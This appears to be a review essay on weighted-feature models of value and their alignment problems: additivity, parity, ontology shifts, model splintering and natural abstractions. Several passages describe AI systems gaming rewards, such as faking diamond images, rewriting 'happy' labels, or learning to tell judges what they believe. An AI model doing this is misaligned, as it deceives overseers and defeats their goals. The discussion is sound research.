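Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that addition fails even in cases where reasons seem to add up. In the model he criticises, each relevant fact scores +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and each score is multiplied by the fact's weight. In this model, you should do something if the total is above zero.

Keeling contrasts two kinds of case. In the first, you should buy a plant only if it needs little water and flowers in summer. In the second, you should go into a shop if it sells baked beans, purple scarves or both, the last two items on your list. If every weight is 1, the totals are as follows.

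| Facts that hold | Total | Act if total is above 0 | Act if total is 0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| One | 0 | No | Yes |
| Neither | −2 | No | No |

The stricter threshold suits the plant and the looser one suits the shop, and changing the weights can't make either threshold suit both. For either fact to be sufficient under the stricter threshold, w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ would both have to be positive. For both facts to be necessary under the looser threshold, both differences would have to be negative. Neither is possible, because each difference is the negative of the other.

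Keeling considers four repairs and rejects them all:

- The threshold could vary from case to case, but something other than the weights would have to set it. A witness may have to say whether two defendants both entered a bank, or whether at least one of them did. The same two facts matter in each case, but the thresholds differ.
- The model could add a constant to every total. A constant of −1 gives the right answers for the plant and +1 gives the right answers for the shop, but no single constant works for both. Keeling also objects that the constant corresponds to nothing people consider when they deliberate.
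- Each weight could be a range, such as 0.5 to 1. Requiring a positive total for every weight in the range suits the plant, while requiring it for at least one suits the shop. The model must still choose between the two rules.
- Facts that don't hold could count 0 instead of −1. With the stricter threshold, this handles the shop but not the plant, since two facts that each contribute nothing positive can't have a positive sum.

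The dilemma is less serious for a format that compares options. Keeling's proof assumes that all other considerations balance out, and he doesn't extend it to the usual case, where they don't. Suppose the price of the plant counts −3 and each good quality counts +2 if present and 0 if absent. Buying the plant then scores −1 with one quality and +1 with both, against 0 for not buying it. Similarly, if stopping at the shop counts −1 and each item counts +2, going in scores +1 with one item, +3 with both and −1 with neither. In these examples, the constants that Keeling finds mysterious are the ordinary drawbacks of acting.

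Adding up weights fails, even with a constant included, when the right answer depends on exactly one of two facts being true. Keeling imagines a bomb with one switch in London and another in Chicago, which explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both switches are up, and two villains separately plan to flip one each. We should panic if one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. If each villain's success adds to the case for panic, two successes can't remove it. Keeling accepts that a defender of addition can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode.

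### Options that are on a par

Debreu's theorem assumes that preferences are complete, and the philosopher Ruth Chang denies that values always have this structure. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically, each is better in some respects, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Her examples include choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect, and between living in the country and living in the city.

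The usual test for such a case is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were equal, a slightly higher salary for the architect would make architecture better. Many people would still find neither career better, so the two were not equal. No single set of weights can represent this, because it gives each career a number, and if the numbers are equal, any improvement to one career breaks the tie.

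According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang thinks most AI systems are built on the false assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She proposes designing systems that recognise hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. She also claims that the way options in a hard choice compare never makes it acceptable to decide by tossing a coin.

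In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) agrees with Chang that a system which maximises a weighted sum cannot identify hard choices, but criticises Chang for not engaging with particular technologies. One alternative to a weighted sum is to list every option that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang points out that this doesn't identify hard choices either. Nobody finds it hard to choose between preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake, yet both can be on the list because the cake is better in one respect.

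Wang proposes using several slightly different sets of weights and counting one option as better only if every set ranks it higher. Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for affordability and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 and 6.

| Weights (affordability, architecture) | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with affordability 6.1 | Lisbon with affordability 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0.9 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.31 | 11.3 |
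| 0.9, 1.1 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.89 | 10.7 |

The two sets of weights disagree about the original cities, so the choice is hard. They still disagree after a small improvement to Lisbon, but a large one makes both favour Lisbon. The system can therefore keep the weighted-feature format if it does not rely on a single correct set of weights. Wang has not tested whether this works in practice.

This reproduces the pattern of comparisons that Chang describes, but it doesn't show that a coin toss would be wrong. Wang thinks that choosing arbitrarily is fine between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in a grave case such as deciding whether to leave a dependent mother and go to fight the Nazis. Some philosophers deny that the options stand in any special relation and say that we just don't know which is better. On that view, one set of weights may be correct even if nobody knows what it is.

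Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, or may have picked arbitrarily between options that were equal or on a par. Wang argues that choices alone can't reliably distinguish these possibilities, so an observer who fits one set of weights to a system's choices may describe its values as more precise than they are.

### Redefining the features

Schwarz defends additivity by arguing that apparent counterexamples leave out a feature that matters. He likes cycling and listening to music, but not both at once, because then he can't focus on either. The missing feature is being able to focus, which he also cares about. In Kant's case, it is whether people get what they deserve.

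The reply works neatly for Kant. Suppose the four possibilities have these values:

| Person | Virtuous | Gets what they deserve | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | Yes | No | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | No | Yes | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | No | No | 0 |

No weights on virtue and happiness give these values, because happiness adds 2 points for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one. But a weight of 4 on virtue and 2 on getting what one deserves gives all four. This description still uses only two features, and they can occur in any combination. It would have failed if a vicious and unhappy person had a value of 3, because getting what one deserves would then add 3 points for vicious people but only 2 for virtuous people.

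The cycling example is less informative. If cycling with music always prevents Schwarz from focusing, he can't compare doing both with and without focus. The new feature then works like a separate weight on the combination. Two activities give four cases, and a starting value plus three weights can fit any four values. If ten yes-or-no features each had a weight and every combination of two or more had another, the agent would need 1,023 weights and a starting value, which is as many numbers as the 1,024 separate values that additivity was supposed to avoid.

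Schwarz accepts that, if nothing else works, everything that matters can count as a single feature, which makes the hypothesis fit any values. He therefore treats additivity as a constraint on how to think about value rather than a claim that evidence could refute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly suggests that if preferences over some attributes are not separable, those attributes don't capture all of the agent's basic desires. This is useful advice for finding features, but it can't count as evidence that the format fits, because in the extreme case the only feature is "goodness", which doesn't specify what the agent values.

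A related argument is that additivity is a significant claim only when the parts can exist on their own. Someone can cut a painting in half and judge each half separately, and the values of the halves may or may not add up to the value of the whole. A proposition such as "this person is happy" is never true on its own, because the person must also be either virtuous or not. For propositions, one can always choose parts that add up. If three possible outcomes are worth 6, 4 and 2, we can assign 0 to "not the first outcome", 2 to "not the second" and 4 to "not the third". The first outcome has the last two features, so its total is 6, and the totals for the other two outcomes are also correct. But these features don't explain why the first outcome is best.

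Adding features also risks counting the same thing twice. In the textbook's flat-hunting example, the small central flat scores −2 and the larger suburban one 0. If we add +1 to the central flat for a short commute and +1 for getting up later, and subtract the same points from the suburban flat, the scores become 0 and −2, which reverses the choice. But a short commute and a later start are part of what makes the location good, so the original scores already included them.

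Even well-chosen features may not satisfy the technical conditions for additivity. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues for an algebraic alternative to Debreu's approach. A commenter on Schwarz's post doubts one such algebraic condition, restricted solvability. If two outcomes differ in only one feature, and the value of a third lies between theirs, this condition requires that some change to that feature would make the first outcome exactly as good as the third.

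The commenter imagines a single feature that records both how happy people are and whether they deserve it. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more, this feature might contribute between 10 and 20 points for them and between 0 and 5 for everyone else. It could then never contribute 7 points, so it could not match an outcome that needed exactly 7.

Schwarz agrees that the condition could fail in this way but suspects it is not a serious constraint. The commenter also suggests adding imaginary options to fill the gap, finding weights for the larger set, and then removing the extra options. This may work for happiness, but it can't work for the five-feature ranking above, because any weights that fitted a larger set of options would also fit the original ones, and no weights do.

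### Letting the weights depend on context

Tucker keeps addition but gives up fixed weights. In his account, each reason has a default weight, which the context can change before the weights are added. Coercion can reduce the weight of a promise to zero, and the presence of another reason can reduce a weight without removing it. Only basic reasons enter the sum, and each part of their weight counts once. Addition can therefore handle Horty's example of a runner for whom heat and rain are each worse alone than together. Heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so the sum includes the total misery rather than heat and rain separately.

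Dalia Drai objects that defenders of this approach can avoid any counterexample by adjusting the weights. Tucker replies that a factor that changes weights in one case must change them systematically in others, so arbitrary adjustments lead to implausible results elsewhere.

Tucker's example of a husband who can save either his wife or two strangers shows how one could check this. Suppose each life has a weight of 10. The marriage could be a separate reason worth 10, or it could double the weight of the wife's wellbeing. Either way, saving her scores 20, the same as saving the strangers. Tucker prefers the doubling explanation because the husband acts only for his wife's sake, not also for the sake of the marriage.

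The two explanations give different answers in other cases. Suppose the husband can prevent either his wife or two strangers from each breaking a leg, and each broken leg has a weight of 1. If the marriage doubles the weight of his wife's injury, the options are again equal. If the marriage is a separate reason that applies only when the marriage itself is at stake, helping the strangers has more weight, by 2 to 1.

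Context-dependent weights can therefore make predictions, but they save storage only if each weight depends on few other features. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, and each feature's weight could depend in any way on the other nine. Each weight would then need 512 versions, so the agent would have to store 5,120 numbers, five times as many as a complete table of values would contain.

These arguments can show whether weights could represent a given set of preferences over a given set of features, but not whether any person or AI system has such preferences or has a world model that contains those features.

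## What happens to the weights when the system's concepts change

A weight can affect a system's choices only if the system's world model contains the feature the weight multiplies. But world models change as systems learn, and a better model may use different concepts from those the designers had in mind when they chose the weights.

### The diamond maximiser

AI safety researchers study this problem with an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. They give the agent unlimited computing power and no rivals, so that any remaining difficulty comes from connecting the goal to the world model. In the weighted-feature format, the agent has one feature, the number of such atoms, with a weight of +1.

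Suppose the agent's world model is whichever computer program best predicts the signal from its camera. The designers can read the program's predictions because they know the format of a camera signal. But they have no general way to find carbon atoms in the program's internals, so they can't attach the weight to actual diamonds. If they attach it to images of diamonds in the camera signal, the agent can get a high score by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

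The designers could instead restrict the agent to models written in a vocabulary they understand. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and they require every model to describe the world as indivisible atoms, with carbon as type 6. A rule can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to four others. But once experiments reveal nuclei, none of the permitted models describes the world correctly. The simplest one that still predicts the camera signal may be a giant computer, built of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the camera. The weight on diamond would still be +1, but the agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer rather than in the real world.

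A chemist who learned about nuclei would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on valuing diamonds. It is hard to state a rule that would make an agent do the same. Even with such a rule, the new model would include distinctions that the old one couldn't express. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon.

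An agent would probably run into this problem long before it discovered any new physics. Finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it.

### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early proposal for carrying an agent's utilities from its old world model to a new one. Defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input would avoid the problem, since that input keeps the same format however the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world outside the agent, and any signal is only a stand-in for that world that the agent may learn to manipulate.

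Each model in de Blanc's procedure has a finite number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. An action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensory signals with certain probabilities. A map, φ, takes each new state and gives a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state t is then an average of the old utilities:

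U_new(t) = φ(s₁ given t) × U_old(s₁) + … + φ(sₙ given t) × U_old(sₙ)

Because the map starts from the new states, every one of them gets a utility.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. One test is to translate a state from the new model into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. This prediction should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensory signals. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

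The paper's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility |
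|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

We can now see what the procedure does to a weighted sum. If the old utility is w₁·f₁ + … + wₙ·fₙ, putting this into the average and collecting the terms for each weight gives

U_new(t) = w₁ × E[f₁ given t] + … + wₙ × E[fₙ given t]

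Here E[f₁ given t] is the average value of the first feature over the old states, using the probabilities that φ assigns to t. The weights stay the same, and each feature becomes its expected old value given the new state t.

This makes the translation look easier than it is. Suppose the agent in the corridor also gets 0.1 points for each step it stands from the left end. In the old model, the number of steps was 0, 1, 2 or 3. After translation, the five squares count as 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 steps. If the agent cared about actual steps, the numbers should be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it cared about how far along the corridor it was, they should be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The weight is still 0.1, but the procedure gives neither set of numbers, so the difficulty is now in translating the features.

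The weights carry over this way only because the old value was a sum. Suppose it was instead the product of two features, and a new state corresponds to a 50% chance of an old state with both features and a 50% chance of one with neither. Each feature then has an expected value of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.25, but the expected value of the product is 0.5. The agent would have to translate the product as a separate feature.

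The formula also looks like Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of a proposition, but its probabilities don't express the agent's uncertainty, as Jeffrey's do. An agent on new square 3 may know exactly where it is, and φ still assigns probability 1/2 to each of two old squares, because that makes the models' predictions agree best. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on what the agent or its designers would want after learning about the fifth square.

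De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a way to start discussion. The method covers only models with finitely many states, requires the agent's senses and possible actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large ontologies. The problem is simpler when every old feature is a weighted sum of new ones, because linear algebra then gives the new weights directly.

### One feature that turns out to be two

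An assistant with a weight of −5 on "private data exposed" can run into trouble, even without any change in physics, if it learns to distinguish two events that this feature lumped together. Until now, data leaving the encrypted store and an outsider reading it have always happened together.

Let b be the weight on data leaving the store and a the weight on an outsider reading it. Every past choice is consistent with any pair of weights for which

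a + b = −5

The assistant then thinks of plan C, which fully meets the request in two hours. Under this plan, data leaves the store, but no outsider reads it. Plan C scores 3 + b − 1 = 2 + b, while plan B, the slow plan that exposes nothing, still scores −0.2.

| Weight on an outsider reading the data (a) | Weight on data leaving the store (b) | Score of plan C | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 2 | C |
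| −3 | −2 | 0 | C |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | B |
| 0 | −5 | −3 | B |

Plan C wins if b is above −2.2 and loses if b is below it. More examples of the old kind won't help determine b, because all these pairs of weights give the same scores whenever the two events coincide. We can't infer from the old choices that both weights are negative, because weights of −7 and +2 fit just as well. Those weights might be right if copies outside the store protected users from losing their data.

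Asking someone to compare plan C with plan B does help. If they prefer plan C, b must be above −2.2. This still assumes that the effects of the two events add up, which the old data can't show either. The combination could have its own weight, and then only the sum of all three weights would be fixed at −5. For example, data leaving the store might matter only if somebody reads it. The old feature can be separable from "request met" and "hours spent" even if its two halves aren't separable from each other.

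De Blanc's procedure would set b without anyone's input. If φ gives plan C's outcome a probability p of corresponding to an old state in which private data was exposed, plan C beats plan B when p is below 0.44, the same threshold as for plan A's risk of exposure. But p depends on how closely an unread leak resembles an ordinary exposure in its causes, effects and appearance. If every leak triggers the same alarms and investigation, p could be high, and the assistant would avoid plan C even if users cared only about who read their data.

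### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he defines it as what happens when the features underlying a goal or reward function break down. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the old concepts to the new situation.

His example is an AI system that gets a reward for images labelled "happy". At first, each image of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and each image of an unsmiling person has "sad". The system then becomes able to change the text, and it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. The expression and the word were perfectly correlated in the original images, so the reward could have been about either. The weights on the expression and the word are in the same position as a and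 b.

Armstrong's group published a benchmark in which a system has to notice when such features no longer occur together and produce several possible interpretations of the reward for people to choose between. It isn't obvious how many interpretations there should be. When an image shows one handwritten zero above another, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any stroke of either zero would be enough to classify the image, so there are hundreds of possible features. Armstrong found that new, unlabelled images determine which of them are worth separating. If the system sees many images of a zero above a one, it should separate top from bottom. If the images mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should divide the features differently.

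This is useful for the assistant because it only has to detect when a plan separates things that used to occur together, rather than anticipate every way "private data exposed" could split. But any new plan separates something. For example, if every past exposure happened on a weekday, a weekend exposure would separate the two. Armstrong puts all changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, where the extrapolation is trivial, to a change of ontology.

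Some old concepts have one clear successor. When physicists revised energy for relativity, there was little doubt about which new quantity to call energy. But temperature has at least two, the quantity in modern physics and the feeling of hot or cold. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows whether values can always be extrapolated safely, and he regards the question as largely a matter for experiment.

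Armstrong is more hopeful about one important case, a system that learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits its training is that it should value videos of happy people. But a system with a good world model should also find the hypothesis that the videos show real people whose happiness matters, since this fits the data far better than hypotheses about, say, stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If designers can rule out the first hypothesis, the second should be a strong candidate. Armstrong says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

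### Values about things nobody observes

Unlike De Blanc's agent, which has to translate its own values, a system that works for people has to translate their values from world models that it can't inspect. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables, things that a model infers rather than observes. For example, we infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light that reaches our eyes.

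People also want these things to be true, whether or not they find out. Wentworth imagines a system that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as high as one without a genocide. If they sometimes see mass graves in pictures of news broadcasts and rank those worlds low, the system may learn only that killings should stay out of the news.

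The system should aim at what people care about, not at their impression of it. But what people care about may be a latent variable in their model of the world that corresponds to nothing real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants more than to believe that ghosts are happy, yet there are no ghosts for the system to help. The system may make bad predictions if it uses the person's world model, but its own better model may not define the thing the person values. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the general task of finding what in the world, if anything, corresponds to a model's latent variables. It is ontology identification starting from the person's concepts.

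De Blanc's map would give a value to a feature such as the happiness of ghosts even after the system stops believing in ghosts, because it matches every new state to a mixture of old states, all of which contain ghosts. If the mixture of happy and unhappy ghosts is the same for every new state, the feature adds the same amount to every option and never affects a choice, which seems right. But if the person used to blame creaking floorboards on unhappy ghosts, the mixture will vary with the creaking, and the system will slightly prefer quiet floors. Some people might accept that preference as the nearest available substitute, while others would say the weight should have been dropped when the system stopped believing in ghosts.

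Observing the person's behaviour doesn't settle such questions. People's choices depend on what they believe about latent variables, so we can't infer from those choices what they would want if their beliefs were wrong. We also can't infer how much they care about things that none of their choices affect, such as the life of a stranger they will never influence.

Many latent variables do correspond to something in the world, however. Examining one tree would tell even an alien with a completely different world model a good deal about other trees, so the alien would have a reason to develop a concept of trees much like ours.

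### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises the point about trees. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, also by Wentworth, divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters to distant parts of the world. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries. If all three are true, a capable AI system will probably have concepts close to many of ours, and those concepts should mostly survive improvements in its world model.

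*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concept must be available to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so once you know its value, observing one part tells you nothing more about the other. The theorem states that Bob's latent variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever one he uses, exactly when each part of the world is enough on its own to determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

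If each part alone determines Alice's variable, both parts contain information about it. Bob's variable has to account for everything the parts share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his latent variable, because both satisfy the conditions. A guarantee that covers every latent variable Bob could use has to cover these two, so each part must determine Alice's variable.

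Temperature is a good example. If a gas is in equilibrium, you can measure its temperature in any sizeable region, and once you know it, you can learn nothing about the detailed motion of the molecules in one region from their motion in another. The bias of a die explains what its rolls have in common, but it doesn't qualify if each part of the world is a single roll, because you can't determine the bias from one roll. Large batches of rolls come closer to qualifying, and the theorem also has an approximate version, in which Bob's variable leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's.

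The same test applies to the assistant. The server's logs are one part of the world, and the later behaviour of outsiders is the other. While data leaving the store and outsiders reading it always happen together, either part may be enough to show that private data was exposed. When they don't, the logs show only that data left, and the outsiders' behaviour shows only that someone read it. The old feature therefore loses its guarantee in the cases where the assistant needs to know what the feature means.

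Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem covers only agents who make the same predictions about the two parts. A new ontology often brings new predictions, as when an agent finds that crossing the corridor takes four moves instead of three. The theorem therefore helps identify which concepts carry over safely between two equally good descriptions of the same observations, but it helps less when one description replaces a worse one.

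As evidence that minds converge on similar concepts in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have likely meanings in mind. They also cite recognisable concepts inside neural networks, though only measurement can show how stable such learned features are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to natural abstraction. He thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it.

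### Attaching values to learned concepts

If a system already has a suitable concept, its designers don't have to define it. For example, they could find the system's concept of diamond and make the system value it, instead of writing a rule for counting carbon atoms.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* presents Wentworth's version of this idea, "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that natural abstraction is true and that the system contains a general search process, which can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what is happening inside a neural network, to find both the concept and the search process, and then set the concept as the goal. Wentworth expects that they would more often have to build the goal from several of the system's concepts than find it as a single concept, and that they would have to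 repeat the operation as training changed the system.

One commenter on the post doubts that capable systems will contain a search process that anyone can redirect. Another cites Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on shortcuts that work only for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. In the weighted-feature format, new weights may therefore change how a system rates finished plans while old shortcuts still determine which plans it considers.

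Wentworth replies that a general search process can generate shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any destination. He adds that people redirect their own search all the time. One person he knows has had to house 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas and deal with neighbours' complaints about a party. This shows that general search is possible, but the commenter could still be right that training favours more specialised methods. Wentworth doesn't think the proposal is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, and he warns that a change in the system's ontology could make the target stop working.

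A proposal by Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, is even closer to the weighted-feature format. He assumes that such a system has one part that forms thoughts and another that assigns them values. As a simplification, he treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Developers could then find the pattern of activity for a concept such as "human flourishing" and give it a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero. A sympathetic account, *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, describes this as evoking a set of learned representations and setting the weights from them.

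The plan depends on finding the right pattern of activity, though it doesn't require a definition of human flourishing. If developers look for activity that occurs when somebody in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words, so they would have to check when else the pattern is active and what it connects to. If they set every other weight to zero, the system would assign no value to charging its battery until it had worked out how this would help people flourish. Byrnes suggests letting useful steps acquire some value of their own. The system would then have additional weights, and it might eventually value some of those steps at the expense of the original goal.

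The concept itself may also be a poor target. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if natural abstraction is true in a weak form, the concepts that correspond to what people care about could be very fuzzy. This fuzziness matters more for valuing a concept than for understanding it. A vague idea of flourishing may be good enough to classify ordinary lives, but a system searching for the highest-scoring plan will also consider extraordinary lives, and the scores based on that idea may then be close to arbitrary.

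Byrnes has become more critical of his own plan. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he writes that the plan has severe issues, which may or may not be solvable. He is mainly concerned that it seems to clash with continuous learning, unfamiliar situations and concept extrapolation. The developers choose a weight at one moment, but the system keeps changing the concept they attached it to.

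### What a system learns to value from rewards

Developers usually train values into a system instead of setting them by hand, and training can put weight on the wrong feature even when the right one is available. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade (2026) considers a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. The actor proposes a reply, the model predicts how the user will respond, and the critic scores the reply. Developers train the critic to predict the reward human judges will give, and the critic can use anything the model represents.

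If the judges try to reward honesty, the critic could score a reply higher when it matches what the model believes. But the model also represents what the judge believes, since it has to predict people's responses, so the critic could compare the reply with the judge's beliefs instead. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to replies they believe and 0 to the rest, and the model's own beliefs are true.

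| Judge | Reply | Matches the model's belief | Matches the judge's belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken | True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken | False | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the judge is right, the two features have the same value and only the sum of their weights matters, as with the two halves of "private data exposed". When the judge is mistaken, the features differ, and the weights that fit all four rows are 0 on the model's belief and 1 on the judge's. In this case more data does determine how to divide the weight, but it puts all of it on telling people what they already think. Skade argues that both comparisons would be about equally simple for the critic to learn, so simplicity gives no reason to expect it to favor honesty.

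Skade discusses using AI systems to help the judges make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes would reduce the second feature's advantage. If the judges made none in training, though, the last two rows would disappear and the weights would again be undetermined. The feedback would no longer penalise honesty, but the critic might still not have learned it.

Skade warns readers to treat the analysis with caution, and says that present language models don't work like this chatbot. They have no separate critic, and they begin by learning to predict human writing, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. Skade worries that further training on rewards may weaken the influence of that early learning. The argument is a good reason to doubt that rewarding honest-looking answers is enough, but it doesn't establish how often real systems learn the wrong feature.

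A commenter on Skade's post argues that natural abstraction offers less protection here than one might hope. Natural abstraction concerns structure in the environment, which a world model has to capture to predict well, whereas the critic has to predict rewards. The critic will probably inherit the world model's concepts, because those are what it has to work with. But a reward is a single number and contains much less information than an image, so it does less to make different critics learn the same thing. Capable systems might therefore converge on similar features and still give them very different weights.

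Another commenter replies that many single-number rewards can together convey a lot over the course of training, especially if a capable system assigns them using detailed criteria. The commenter adds that developers are already moving in this direction and that learning from human writing also biases models towards human concepts, but doesn't think this is enough for optimism. This is a fair reply to the claim that rewards carry too little information, but it doesn't answer the argument about honesty. Rewards based on detailed criteria still depend on what the evaluator believes, so a more informative signal could teach the critic the evaluator's mistakes more precisely.

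Setting a weight directly, as Byrnes proposes, avoids this problem at first. If the system then keeps learning from rewards, the same pressure will act on the weight the developers chose.

### Whether any fixed set of values can stay right

Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally, in *The Specification Trap*, that no method can make a system reliably share human values by having it optimise a formal representation of them, whether this is a reward function, a list of written principles or a model of people's preferences. Two of his three premises are that facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to value, and that some human values have no common measure. The third, which concerns changing concepts, is that a capable system alters the world in which it acts, so any fixed statement of values will eventually fail to fit it.

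He gives the example of a system trained to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later, the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" now covers two features, clarity and accuracy about how the system works, and the original training didn't distinguish them. In another example, a system asks users for consent before taking important actions. Users come to trust it so much that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. They still give explicit approval, but it is no longer clear that they are deciding freely.

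In both cases, one feature turns out to be two. The assistant's designers can see that plan C moves data without anyone reading it, so they can say what they think of it. But the people who rate explanations can't reliably tell an accurate one from one that only sounds right, so their ratings will keep combining the two features, and collecting more ratings won't separate the weights.

Designers could keep updating the system's values, but Spizzirri argues that each update produces another fixed representation, which the next change can make obsolete, so continual learning only turns "a static trap into a moving trap". This means the work would never be finished, but the errors between updates need not be serious. Their severity would depend on how quickly concepts change, how soon somebody notices and how much harm the system can do in the meantime. Natural abstraction, if true, also gives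 some reason to expect many concepts to change slowly. Spizzirri accepts that current methods have great practical value and presents his argument as setting a limit on them. He would prefer systems to develop values through interaction, but acknowledges that such values could diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect.

Wang's idea of using several sets of weights to identify hard choices could also apply here. The assistant would consult someone whenever the pairs of weights that add up to −5 give different results, as they do for plans B and C. This is cautious, but it relies on other concepts staying intact, because the system has to recognise the people it should ask. A change in its world model could split "the user" or "approval" as easily as "private data exposed".

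## Translating weights between two sets of concepts

Asking someone to choose between two plans helps reveal their values only if they know what the plans do. A user who doesn't notice that plan C moves data out of the encrypted store may choose it because it is faster. An assistant that takes this choice at face value will conclude that the user doesn't mind the data being moved. Lang and Forré developed a theory for such cases. They distinguish what happened from what the evaluator believes happened, and work out when a system can still learn the evaluator's values. They also cover systems whose features differ from the evaluator's.

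### Feedback about what people believe

The theory starts from the usual weighted sum. If f(x) is the list of feature strengths that a person's ontology gives to a course of events x, and the reward object w is the matching list of weights, the value of x is the inner product of the two lists:

V(x) = w · f(x)

The evaluator may not know the true strengths. They have a second list, g(x), of the strengths they believe to be present, and they base their feedback on that:

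F(x) = w · g(x)

Both formulas contain the same weights, so the evaluator can be wrong about the facts but not about how much the facts matter to them. A system that knows what the evaluator believed can work out the weights from the feedback, then apply them to what really happened. The theory can also cover an evaluator who knows about a feature but isn't thinking about it, if g(x) includes only salient features.

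Lang and Forré give an example with four features and four children's stories. The evaluator's feedback is −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the recovered weights are −2, 2, 1 and −1. For a simple version with the same numbers, suppose the features are how frightening, funny, instructive and long a story is, and the evaluator believes the following:

| Story | Frightening | Funny | Instructive | Long | Feedback |
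|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The fourth story scores 4 for being funny with strength 2, so the weight on "funny" is 2. The second story is funny and long but scores only 1, so the weight on "long" is −1. The third story then gives a weight of 1 on "instructive", and the first gives a weight of −2 on "frightening".

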